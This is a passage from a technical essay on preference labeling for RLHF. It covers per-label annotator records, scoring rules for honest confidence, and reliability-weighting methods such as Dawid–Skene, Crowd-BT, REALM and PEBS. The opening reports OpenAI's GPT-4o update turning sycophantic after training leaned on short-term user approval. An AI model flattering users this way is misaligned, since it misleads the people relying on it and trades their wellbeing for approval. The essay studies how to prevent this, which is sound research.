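OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On May 2 it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more influence and offer an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests looked good.

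Going back to the March version had not solved the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the clearest evidence of a change in training. The company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test results. If it did, the results have the same weakness as an A/B test that counts clicks. Some outside support comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries,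 who report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners also helped OpenAI with an October 2025 update by writing model answers, rating responses or advising. OpenAI reports that clinicians reviewed over 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, depending on the category. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, this agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, so labels of this kind need more than one rater even when the raters are specialists.

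OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety testing at the same time. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers in this category rose from 50.7% for the August model to 97.6% for the October one. On a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains why the August model did so poorly.

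OpenAI has continued to use user preferences in this work. When it later tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, it also checked whether users liked the answers less in everyday chats and found no meaningful difference. It used this check to look for side effects on users, not as evidence that the answers were safe.

The commercial pressure continues. Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI now lets people choose among several personalities. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

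Outsiders can check few of these changes. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the April launch and what results a model needed to pass. OpenAI's promise to stop a launch on testers' advice is especially hard to verify, because the public may never hear about a version that the company decides not to release.

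## What to record with each label: expertise, evidence inspected and confidence

OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the April 2025 update, but that feeling was hard to weigh against thousands of clicks. It would have helped to know which conversations had worried them, what they had checked and how sure they were. A developer needs similar information about any preference label before deciding how much weight to give it.

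Few datasets record the annotator's expertise, the evidence they inspected or their confidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that researchers usually get only the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp. Some datasets also identify the annotator, but not reliably.

### A completed record

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee. Answer A recommends acetaminophen and makes two claims: ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and acetaminophen doesn't affect warfarin. Answer B recommends ibuprofen. A cardiologist compares the answers but checks only the first claim.

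| Field | The cardiologist's record | Error the field can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice (A, B, equal or cannot judge) | A | A guess or a tie that looks like a preference |
| Strength | Much better | A trivial difference that counts as a large one |
| Confidence that A is better | 90% | A doubtful label that counts as a certain one |
| Domain of expertise | Cardiology | A qualification in the wrong subject |
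| How the developer verified it | Medical license and specialist registration | A false or exaggerated claim of expertise |
| Score on test items in the domain | 46 of 50 | A qualified person who judges answers badly |
| Prompt inside the domain? | Partly: warfarin yes, knee pain no | An expert working outside their field |
| Sources opened | Official prescribing information for warfarin | Reliance on memory or on a poor source |
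| Code run | None needed | Broken code that looks correct |
| Claims checked | Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding: supported | A mistake in the checking |
| Claims left unchecked | Acetaminophen doesn't affect warfarin | An error that nobody looked for |
| Machine suggestion shown | None | A copied judgment |
| Time allowed and used | 15 minutes; 6 minutes | A hurried label |
| Instruction version | 3.2 | A change in the rules that looks like a change of opinion |
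| Annotator identifier | K4821 | One person's repeated mistakes |

Regular use of acetaminophen can strengthen warfarin's effect, so the claim the cardiologist didn't check is misleading. A is still the right choice because ibuprofen is the more dangerous recommendation. A developer who learns of the problem later can see that nobody verified this part of the answer, and can search for other labels whose annotators left the same claim unchecked.

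Software can fill in the times, instruction version, annotator identifier and any machine suggestion. The instruction version is especially useful early in a project, when the developer and the data company are still settling what they want. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the first batches they buy for this reason. Labels can drift even when the instructions stay the same, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this. The identifier lets a developer match repeat questions to the person who first answered them.

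### Verifying expertise

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of language models as judges, used 46 contractors to grade material based on documents. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the documents' subject, which is a better standard than MultiPref's, which accepted a degree in any subject. A separate team excluded one annotator, and the researchers showed that restoring this person's 14 reviews would have changed their main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. A developer can run the same check if it keeps excluded labels and the reasons for excluding them.

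A degree doesn't show how well someone judges answers, so a developer should also test this directly. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used such a test to choose people to rate how certain a model's answers sounded. For each language, 15 candidates who reported advanced proficiency rated the same 15 answers, and the researchers kept the six whose ratings best matched their own. They then chose three of the six based on how long each had taken. Candidates for Mandarin also had to write a sentence by hand, partly to keep out bots.

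Fifteen two-option comparisons are enough to catch most people who guess, because a guesser gets at least 12 right less than 2% of the time. But someone who scores 12 could plausibly have a true accuracy from 55% to 93%, so choosing the best few candidates on such a short test partly selects for luck. For the cardiologist's 46 out of 50, the range is 81% to 97%. The record should therefore include the number of items as well as the score.

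Test items should come from the annotator's field and include pairs in which the worse answer sounds more convincing, to catch annotators who judge by tone.

### What the annotator looked at

Experts' prior knowledge can lead them to make labeling errors. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people had to decide whether a text stated a relationship between medical terms. Medical experts were more likely than others to say that the text stated a relationship when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was true. If annotators have to judge whether an answer matches a supplied document, the record should therefore show whether they consulted the document or relied on memory.

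Besides "supported" and "refuted", annotators need a third label for claims they can't settle from the available information. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), one annotator checked 198 claims from a system's answers and found 83% supported, 6% refuted and 12% impossible to settle. Leaving out the unsettled claims raises the supported share to 94%. A developer who sees only that figure would overestimate how much of the output the annotator had confirmed.

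Annotators could paste in the sentence that settled the claim, since a log that a source was open doesn't prove that anyone read the relevant part. This takes a few seconds and lets a reviewer check their reasoning. For code, they could save the command and its output so that someone else can run it again.

Software can also record how people read the answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 crowdworkers judge 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with three people per pair. The software blurred the text until the reader moved the mouse over it, so it could log what order they read in and for how long.

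People returned to text they had already left in 54% of cases, most often in the answer they went on to choose. They skipped more words towards the end of answers, particularly the rejected one. Reading data like this could help a developer find errors that annotators missed. For example, if a dangerous dose appears in the last paragraph of answer A, and the annotator chose A without reaching that paragraph, the label doesn't show that they considered the dose acceptable.

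Reading behavior was only weakly related to agreement. Annotators who disagreed with each other read about 7% more slowly, which added roughly six seconds on a typical pair of answers, and moved between sections slightly more often, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The share of words people read was almost the same whether they agreed or not. These differences are too small to help much in judging a single label.

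De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging people who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure. Their results support a narrower rule of flagging people who go back and forth between the two answers. Only that habit was more common among annotators who disagreed, while rereading was more common among those who agreed. The study had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it can't show which habits lead to accurate judgments.

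### Anchoring by machine suggestions

Annotators increasingly see a language model's judgment before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much this affects them by asking 410 crowdworkers to assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. Some worked alone, while others first saw themes suggested by a model. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that annotators also chose for conversations about Covid-19 in New York.

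| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, including one in which annotators were told that the suggestions came from AI. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers. A developer with no record of what the annotators had seen would probably take the higher agreement and confidence as signs of better labels.

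Labels influenced by a model also make that model look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a labeler finds every correct theme and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. People found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

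Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can point people to a theme they missed, and there was no answer key to check them against. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that experts may be harder to influence than crowdworkers. But there is a similar risk with preference labels whenever annotators can ask a language model for help, as Skywork's annotators could.

The safest procedure is to record the annotator's choice before showing the model's suggestion, then record any change. If annotators need to see the suggestion first, the developer can hide it on a random sample of pairs. For example, if annotators agree with the model on 65% of pairs when they can't see its suggestion and 85% when they can, the suggestions must have changed at least 20% of the labels.

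### Confidence, strength and not knowing

An annotator's confidence in a preference can differ from the strength of that preference. An annotator may be 95% sure that A is slightly better, because the answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in B. Another may think A is much better but be only 60% sure, because the choice depends on a dose they couldn't verify. More checking would help the second annotator but not the first.

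"Equal" and "cannot judge" also need separate buttons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a tie is evidence that two answers deserve similar scores, while "cannot judge" is no evidence about the scores. A developer who counts "cannot judge" as a tie shrinks the score gap between the answers, just as random guesses from raters outside their field do.

People will admit they can't judge only if they don't lose money by admitting it. A developer who pays per completed comparison should therefore also pay annotators for the time they spend reading before they press "cannot judge". The developer can discourage them from pressing it on everything by checking how often they use it on prompts in their own field. Software can also filter these button presses easily, unlike the note that Google required from its raters.

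Research is mixed on whether people can state their confidence accurately. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which confidence scores were usually reliable, but also evidence that unskilled people overestimate themselves. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that people are generally only slightly overconfident on questions with two options but very overconfident when they have to give a numerical range. Its 480 annotators, who identified handwritten digits, therefore answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. A preference label is a choice between two options, so recording confidence as a single percentage is probably reasonable, but the developer should check it on pairs with known answers, where labels with a stated confidence of 90% should be right about 90% of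 the time.

### Paying for honest confidence

If annotators earn more by sounding certain, they have a reason to exaggerate. A suitable scoring rule removes it. The developer mixes pairs with known answers into the work and pays a bonus based on the confidence reported for them. Let the outcome be 1 if the annotator chose the better answer and 0 if not. Under the quadratic rule, the score is

1 − (outcome − report)²

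Under the quadratic scoring rule, 1 − (outcome − report)², an annotator who is 70% sure and reports 0.7 scores 0.91 if right and 0.51 if wrong, for an average of 0.79. If they claim certainty, they score 1 or 0, for an average of 0.70. The linear rule, 1 − |outcome − report|, would instead reward them for claiming certainty.

| Confidence reported by someone who is 70% sure | Average quadratic score | Average linear score |
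|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the annotator's true confidence is p and they report r, the average quadratic score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on r, and it is smallest when r equals p. The average linear score is (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which rises with r whenever p is above one half. Anyone who leans even slightly towards an answer therefore gets the highest average linear score by claiming to be certain.

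The quadratic rule penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. An annotator who is 70% sure but reports 80% lowers their score by only 0.01 on average, or one cent if the maximum bonus is a dollar. The bonus must also rise in proportion to the score. If only scores above 0.95 earn a bonus, the same annotator does best by claiming certainty, because an honest report scores at most 0.91.

A developer can also correct stated confidence afterwards. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a method that adjusts each annotator's confidence according to how often they agreed with others when they stated that level of confidence. If someone agrees with colleagues on only 70% of the labels they gave with 90% confidence, the method would lower the confidence for those labels. This works well if colleagues are usually right, but it would wrongly lower a cardiologist's confidence if the colleagues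 are crowdworkers who miss a drug interaction.

### When there is no correct answer

There is no answer key for which of two condolence messages is warmer, but a developer can ask the annotator what share of other people will choose A. The developer can then score that forecast with the quadratic rule, using a randomly selected person's choice as the outcome. If 70% of people choose A, a forecast of 70% again gets the best average score. The forecast measures how well annotators know other people's tastes, so developers should record it in addition to the annotator's own choice.

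Researchers use a similar idea to check whether models express the right amount of confidence. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that a model's confidence can seem well calibrated against majority votes but be a poor match for how annotators divide. They adjusted the models' confidence to fit the full spread of labels. The adjustment worked as well with one label per example as with the full spread, which is encouraging for projects that can't afford many labels on each pair.

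Peer prediction instead scores an annotator's choice by comparing it with other annotators' choices. Paying for simple agreement would encourage people with unusual tastes to hide them, and people could earn the full amount by always choosing the first answer. A better rule takes how often two annotators agree on the same pairs and subtracts how often their choices match across different pairs. Two annotators who always choose the first answer then score 1 − 1 = 0, while two who are independently right 80% of the time score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

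The rule still rewards shared bias. Annotators who always choose the more confident answer agree on every pair. If that answer appears first in half of the pairs, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the accurate annotators. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty scores highest if all participants start with the same beliefs or if the pool is large and diverse. The paper calls the first condition unrealistic, and a small group of specialists may not meet the second.

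The standard guarantees also concern average scores. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that these guarantees assume people value each additional point equally, which is false if annotators must reach a threshold to keep their jobs. Under their alternative method, honest answers remain best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, but they prove this only for questions with two possible answers.

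### Which fields have evidence behind them

Published documentation schemes cover some of these fields, but for a whole dataset rather than for each label. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a standard description of who produced and annotated a dataset. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It covers annotators' age, first language, relevant training and other characteristics.

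CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical project, covers the annotation work in more detail, including the exact instructions, the pay and how individual answers became the final labels. DataRubrics, introduced in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), puts similar information in a form that software can read. But it defines an expert as either a subject specialist or a member of the group the task is about, so a cardiologist and a heart patient could both count, although they know different things.

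These schemes help outsiders decide whether a dataset suits their purpose. A reader might learn from them that a fifth of the annotators were doctors, but not whether a doctor judged a particular question about warfarin. Even this information would often be an improvement, since Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often give partial reasons or none for their labeling choices.

| Field | Evidence |
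|---|---|
| Preference strength | Tested on MultiPref, with a small and uncertain gain |
| Total time used | Tested on MultiPref, with no gain |
| Reading behavior | Tested on preference pairs, with weak links to agreement |
| Machine suggestion shown | Tested on theme labels, with a large effect |
| Stated confidence | Tested on images, with a benefit that may not justify the time |
| Sources opened, code run and claims checked | Skywork's results support checking; logging each check is a proposal |
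| Expertise and instructions | Part of published schemes, but only for whole datasets |
| Workload, breaks and earlier tasks | Proposed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who haven't tested it |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that stressful work, such as reading distressing material for hours, could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal such a change. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference labeling. A developer could test the idea by randomly assigning the same pairs to the beginning or end of a shift.

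### Costs: time, distorted timings and privacy

Asking annotators about their confidence can take longer than the original task. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked people to identify blurry images, give probabilities for the one or two most likely labels and rule out impossible ones. Image classifiers trained on about six of these detailed answers per image performed about as well as those trained on about 51 plain labels per image. But each detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a plain label, so the detailed answers took about 192 seconds per image and the plain labels about 92.

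A shorter form may be a better use of annotators' time. Collins and colleagues estimate that six people would need 77 seconds in total to give only the most likely label and its probability, and performance was only slightly worse. Recording confidence adds one number to each preference label, which would take about 18 hours for 10,000 labels at their estimate of 6.4 seconds per entry.

Listing sources and claims takes longer. If it takes a specialist 90 seconds per label at $35 an hour, the rate in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, it adds about $8,750 to the cost of 10,000 labels. Completing these fields for a random tenth of the labels would cost about $875 and still show how often annotators leave important claims unchecked. Annotators should learn which pairs are in the sample only after choosing the response they prefer, because they might otherwise check those pairs more carefully.

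Extra questions can also distort the recorded time. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. But only the annotators who saw suggestions had to rate how helpful they were, so the difference doesn't show that suggestions slowed people down. Separate timestamps for each question would have avoided this problem. Logging can also slow people down. Some of the people who tried de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking page complained that it did, and the researchers recommend paying annotators for the extra time.

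Detailed records also make annotators easier to identify. A code such as K4821 offers little protection if the same row describes a 34-year-old Finnish-speaking pediatric cardiologist. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographic information for the dataset as a whole, and using ranges when the group is small. A developer can keep each annotator's field and test score in an internal record, store names separately, and publish only broad categories such as "medicine". De Langis and colleagues warn that mouse movements can also identify people, so the raw logs need similar protection.

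If developers deleted every link between annotators and their labels, annotators couldn't later withdraw their data. CrowdWorkSheets includes a question about whether developers allow withdrawal. Díaz and colleagues also recommend telling annotators, before they accept the work, how the developer will store and publish sensitive information.

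## REALM and related methods: weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Several methods can estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels, as long as an identifier shows who gave which label. They then give more weight in training to labels from more reliable annotators. These weights apply to individual annotators or labels, unlike those in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which set the balance between whole reward signals. A good weight is easiest to identify when the developer already knows how accurate each annotator is.

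### Weights when accuracy is known

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and an expert who is right 90% of the time picks A. The odds that A is better are then 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. A click from a user who is right 60% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If people's errors are independent, these factors multiply. Adding logarithms does the same job, so the best weight for a label from someone with accuracy p is

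weight = log(p/(1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. The developer adds up the weights on each side and takes the answer with the higher total.

| Annotator's accuracy | Weight | Opposing 60% clicks needed to outweigh one label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

If the expert picks A and five users click B, the clicks' weights add up to 2.03, and A still has a 54% probability of being the better answer. A sixth click brings the total to 2.43 and lowers the probability to 44%. Using accuracy itself as the weight would give clicks far too much influence, because two of them (1.2) would outweigh the expert (0.9).

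An annotator who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. If an annotator is right only 10% of the time, perhaps because they read the scale backwards, the developer can reverse their labels, which are then as informative as those of an expert who is right 90% of the time.

Small errors in an annotator's estimated accuracy change the weight most when accuracy is near 100%. Confusing 60% with 65% changes the weight by 0.2, while confusing 97% with 99% changes it by 1.1. Few projects test annotators on enough items to tell 97% from 99%, so it makes sense to cap the weights.

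### Shared errors

The formula can give agreement too much weight when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, every user clicks the answer with the more confident tone, which is better 60% of the time. On the other 90%, they judge independently and are also right 60% of the time. Each user's accuracy is 60%, so the formula still gives six clicks for B a total weight of 2.43. But six users judging independently would rarely all agree, so six clicks for B suggest that the users may have chosen by tone. The correct combined weight is 0.85, about the same as two independent clicks.

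If the expert picks A against these six clicks, the probability that A is the better answer is 79%, not 44%. Twenty unanimous clicks are even weaker evidence than six, because independent users would almost never all agree. Those clicks almost certainly come from the shortcut and should together count as one click.

### A weight for each domain

An annotator's weight should also depend on the subject. Suppose a cardiologist is right on 95% of pairs about heart medicine and 60% of pairs about contract law. The correct weights are 2.94 and 0.41. If the cardiologist labels equal numbers of pairs on each subject, their overall accuracy is 77.5%, which gives a single weight of 1.24. With that weight, the cardiologist would outvote three users on contract law, where their label should count no more than one user's. On heart medicine, they would lose to four users, although their label should outweigh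 those of seven.

In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of models that give each annotator one reliability number. They describe newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

Estimating a separate weight for each subject takes more data. An annotator who labels 200 pairs spread evenly over ten subjects has only 20 in each. If they are right on 16 of the 20, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the correct weight anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4.

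### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate annotators' error rates without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses the guess to score the annotators, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization, or EM.

The table shows one round of a simplified version in which each annotator has a single accuracy. Five people judged the same eight pairs.

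| Pair | Kim | Lee | Max | Noor | Omar | Majority | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | B | A | B | B |
| 7 | A | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 8 | B | B | A | A | A | A | B |

Kim and Lee each match the majority on seven of the eight pairs, and the other three each match it on five. Treating these shares as accuracies gives Kim and Lee a weight of 1.95 each and the others 0.51 each. On pair 8, Kim and Lee's combined weight of 3.89 exceeds the others' 1.53, so B becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of 91%.

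The method then scores everyone again, counting each pair according to these probabilities. Kim and Lee rise from 88% to 97%, while Max, Noor and Omar fall from 63% to 51%, barely better than guessing. The rounds continue until the estimates settle.

Eight pairs are far too few for real estimates. The example also shows that the method assumes agreement is a sign of reliability. Kim and Lee agree on every pair, but they would produce the same table if they were both using the same shortcut, and no one could tell from the labels.

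The full Dawid–Skene method estimates a separate error rate for each annotator and each possible correct label. For preference labels, it estimates how often an annotator is wrong when the left-hand answer is better and how often they are wrong when the right-hand answer is better. An annotator who always picks the left-hand answer is never wrong in the first case and always wrong in the second. Their choices give no information about which answer is better, so the method ignores them.

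Dawid–Skene treats every pair as having a right answer and every annotator as equally likely to miss it on any pair. Annotators who split over two nearly equal answers therefore look less accurate. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids this by combining the same idea with the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that annotator k prefers A is

P = q × σ(rA − rB) + (1 − q) × σ(rB − rA)

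Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve, and q is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with q = 1 follows the curve, one with q = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with q = 0 favors the lower-scoring response. If A scores 2 points higher, an annotator with q = 0.9 picks it 80% of the time and one with q = 0.6 picks it 58% of the time. If the scores are equal, both pick A half the time, so disagreement on close pairs doesn't lower anyone's estimated reliability.

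Crowd-BT gives each answer its own score, so it works only if annotators compare the same answers repeatedly, but most answers in a preference dataset appear in one or a few comparisons. Estimating reliability from such sparse data requires a model that can predict labels from the text.

### REALM

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate annotators' reliability at the same time. If there are K possible labels, the probability that an annotator gives the label y is

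P(y) = β × (the model's probability of y) + (1 − β)/K

An annotator with β = 1 labels as the model would, and one with β = 0 picks a label at random. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's β together to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

The formula also determines how strongly each label affects the model, and a label has little effect when β is low and the model gives the annotator's choice a low probability. For example, if there are two options and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 10%, a label with a β of 0.9 has 64% of the effect it would have in ordinary training. With a β of 0.2, it has 5%.

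REALM works even when each item has only one label, because the model can generalize from one item to another. Dawid–Skene and majority voting would have no other labels to combine with that one. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four sets of real crowd labels, using versions of Google's Flan-T5 with up to 780 million parameters. The table shows the 250-million-parameter version's accuracy against expert or otherwise trusted labels when every item kept all its crowd labels.

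| Task | Options | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 2 | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 3 | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 2 | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 7 | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

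With one label per item, REALM beat ordinary training by 7.7 points on the personal attacks task. Across the first three tasks, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. It made no difference on the fourth, where the annotators were trained raters of similar quality.

The gains in an ordinary project would probably be smaller. For each task, Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the annotators who agreed most and least with the trusted labels, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 on the Wikipedia tasks. Leaving out the annotators in between makes the unreliable ones easier to identify, and they do more damage if their unreliability is ignored.

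They also simulated annotators on multiple-choice questions, including a case with three annotators who were each right 90% of the time in a different subject and 10% of the time in the other two. A single overall score therefore couldn't distinguish them. With a separate β for each subject, REALM beat ordinary training in every test, by up to 11.75 points. The researchers gave REALM each question's subject, whereas a developer would first have to sort the prompts by subject.

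### The trouble with two options

REALM's estimates are least accurate when annotators choose between only two options, as they do for most preference labels. In one simulated task, PIQA, which consists of two-option questions about everyday physical problems, an annotator who was right 90% of the time received an estimated β of only 0.28.

According to the formula, someone with a β of 0.28 is right at most 0.28 + 0.72/2 = 64% of the time. The log-odds weight for 64% is 0.58, compared with 2.20 for 90%. A developer who took the estimate literally would let two users who are each right 60% of the time outvote this expert.

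The estimate shrinks because, with two options, an unsure model and a guessing annotator both imply a 50–50 split. This makes it hard for REALM to distinguish a reliable annotator on a hard question from someone who guesses. The problem may be worse for preference labels, since many pairs are so close that even careful annotators divide evenly.

REALM still put the PIQA annotators in the right order, giving the two unreliable ones a β of 0.00. Two of the tasks with real crowd labels also had only two options, and REALM improved accuracy on both. The weakness therefore affects the size of the estimates more than the ranking of annotators. It also makes REALM harder to set up, since its accuracy on PIQA ranged from 39% to 66% depending on how fast β could change during training.

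REALM's largest reported gain, from 26% to 76% with the biggest model, also came from PIQA, but it is weak evidence of how the method would do with ordinary crowdworkers. The two unreliable annotators there were wrong 90% of the time, much worse than guessing, so most of the training labels were reversed and ordinary training taught the model to give the wrong answer.

Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't test REALM on preference pairs. The closest evidence comes from *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators with an EM-style procedure. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares chatbots' answers with a reference model's, weighting the annotators raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8%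 to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. These gains are useful and come from real annotators' choices, but a language model judged the answers.

### Annotators with different precision

A simpler option is to add a slope to the Bradley–Terry model. If annotator k has slope b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−b × (rA − rB)))

When A scores 2 points higher, an annotator with a slope of 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, compared with 88% for a slope of 1 and 98% for a slope of 2. Doubling every slope and halving every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average slope to 1.

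A low slope describes an annotator who has trouble seeing small differences, while a low β in REALM describes one who sometimes guesses. When the gap between two answers is 2, an annotator with a slope of 0.5 and one who guesses on 39% of pairs both pick the better answer 73% of the time. When the gap is 5, the low-slope annotator is right 92% of the time and the guesser 80%. Very easy pairs can therefore show which model suits an annotator.

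Liu and colleagues describe how developers can also use slopes to decide whom to ask. On a pair with equal scores, one label from an annotator with a slope of 2 gives as much information about the score gap as four labels from an annotator with a slope of 1. On a pair with a gap of 2, a label from the first annotator gives only about two thirds as much information as one from the second, because the first nearly always picks the higher-scoring response whether the gap is 2 or 4. Careful experts are therefore most useful on close pairs in their field.

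To estimate each annotator's slope, the developer needs an identifier for the annotator and their labels on pairs with a range of gaps. Liu and colleagues' survey explains the model but doesn't report how much using these slopes improves a trained chatbot.

### PEBS: borrowing from the group

All these estimates are unstable for people who have given only a few labels. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The share of the person's own estimate that it keeps is

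share = variance between people/(variance between people + error variance of this person's estimate)

Suppose raters' average scores on a 100-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 10, and each single rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 25. One rater's first five ratings average 20 points above the group. The error variance of that average is 25²/5 = 125, so PEBS keeps 100/(100 + 125), or 44%, of the difference and estimates that the rater is about 9 points more generous than average. If the difference is still 20 points after 50 ratings, PEBS keeps 89% of it, or about 18 points.

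Raj applied PEBS to PRISM's slider scores. For each rater, PEBS estimates how generous they are and how much their score rises when the reward model's score does. This lowered the typical error in predicting a rater's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%). Most of the gain came from estimating each rater's generosity. This adjustment works even when the reward model's scores are meaningless, so it shows little about which answers people prefer.

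PEBS also can't change which of two answers the reward model favors for a given person, as long as that person's ratings rise with the model's scores. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. Raj found a larger benefit from relabeling the preference pairs with the corrected scores and training a new model on them. This raised accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data by 8.8 points for a Llama model in a single run, and by 12.9 points for a Mistral model averaged over seven runs.

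The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and it helps only once a rater has given about five ratings. On MultiPref, whose annotators chose between answers on a short scale, it reduced the error by only 0.47%.

PEBS corrects how people use a scale and doesn't weight their votes, but its shrinkage formula can also stabilize reliability weights. Suppose annotators' accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Someone who gets all five test items right would have an infinite log-odds weight if the developer took the result literally. Shrinkage lowers the estimate to 79% and the weight to 1.30. For someone who gets 50 out of 50, the estimate would be 91% and the weight 2.28. A developer could also shrink an annotator's accuracy in each subject towards their overall accuracy until they have labeled enough pairs.

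### Weighting pairs and labels

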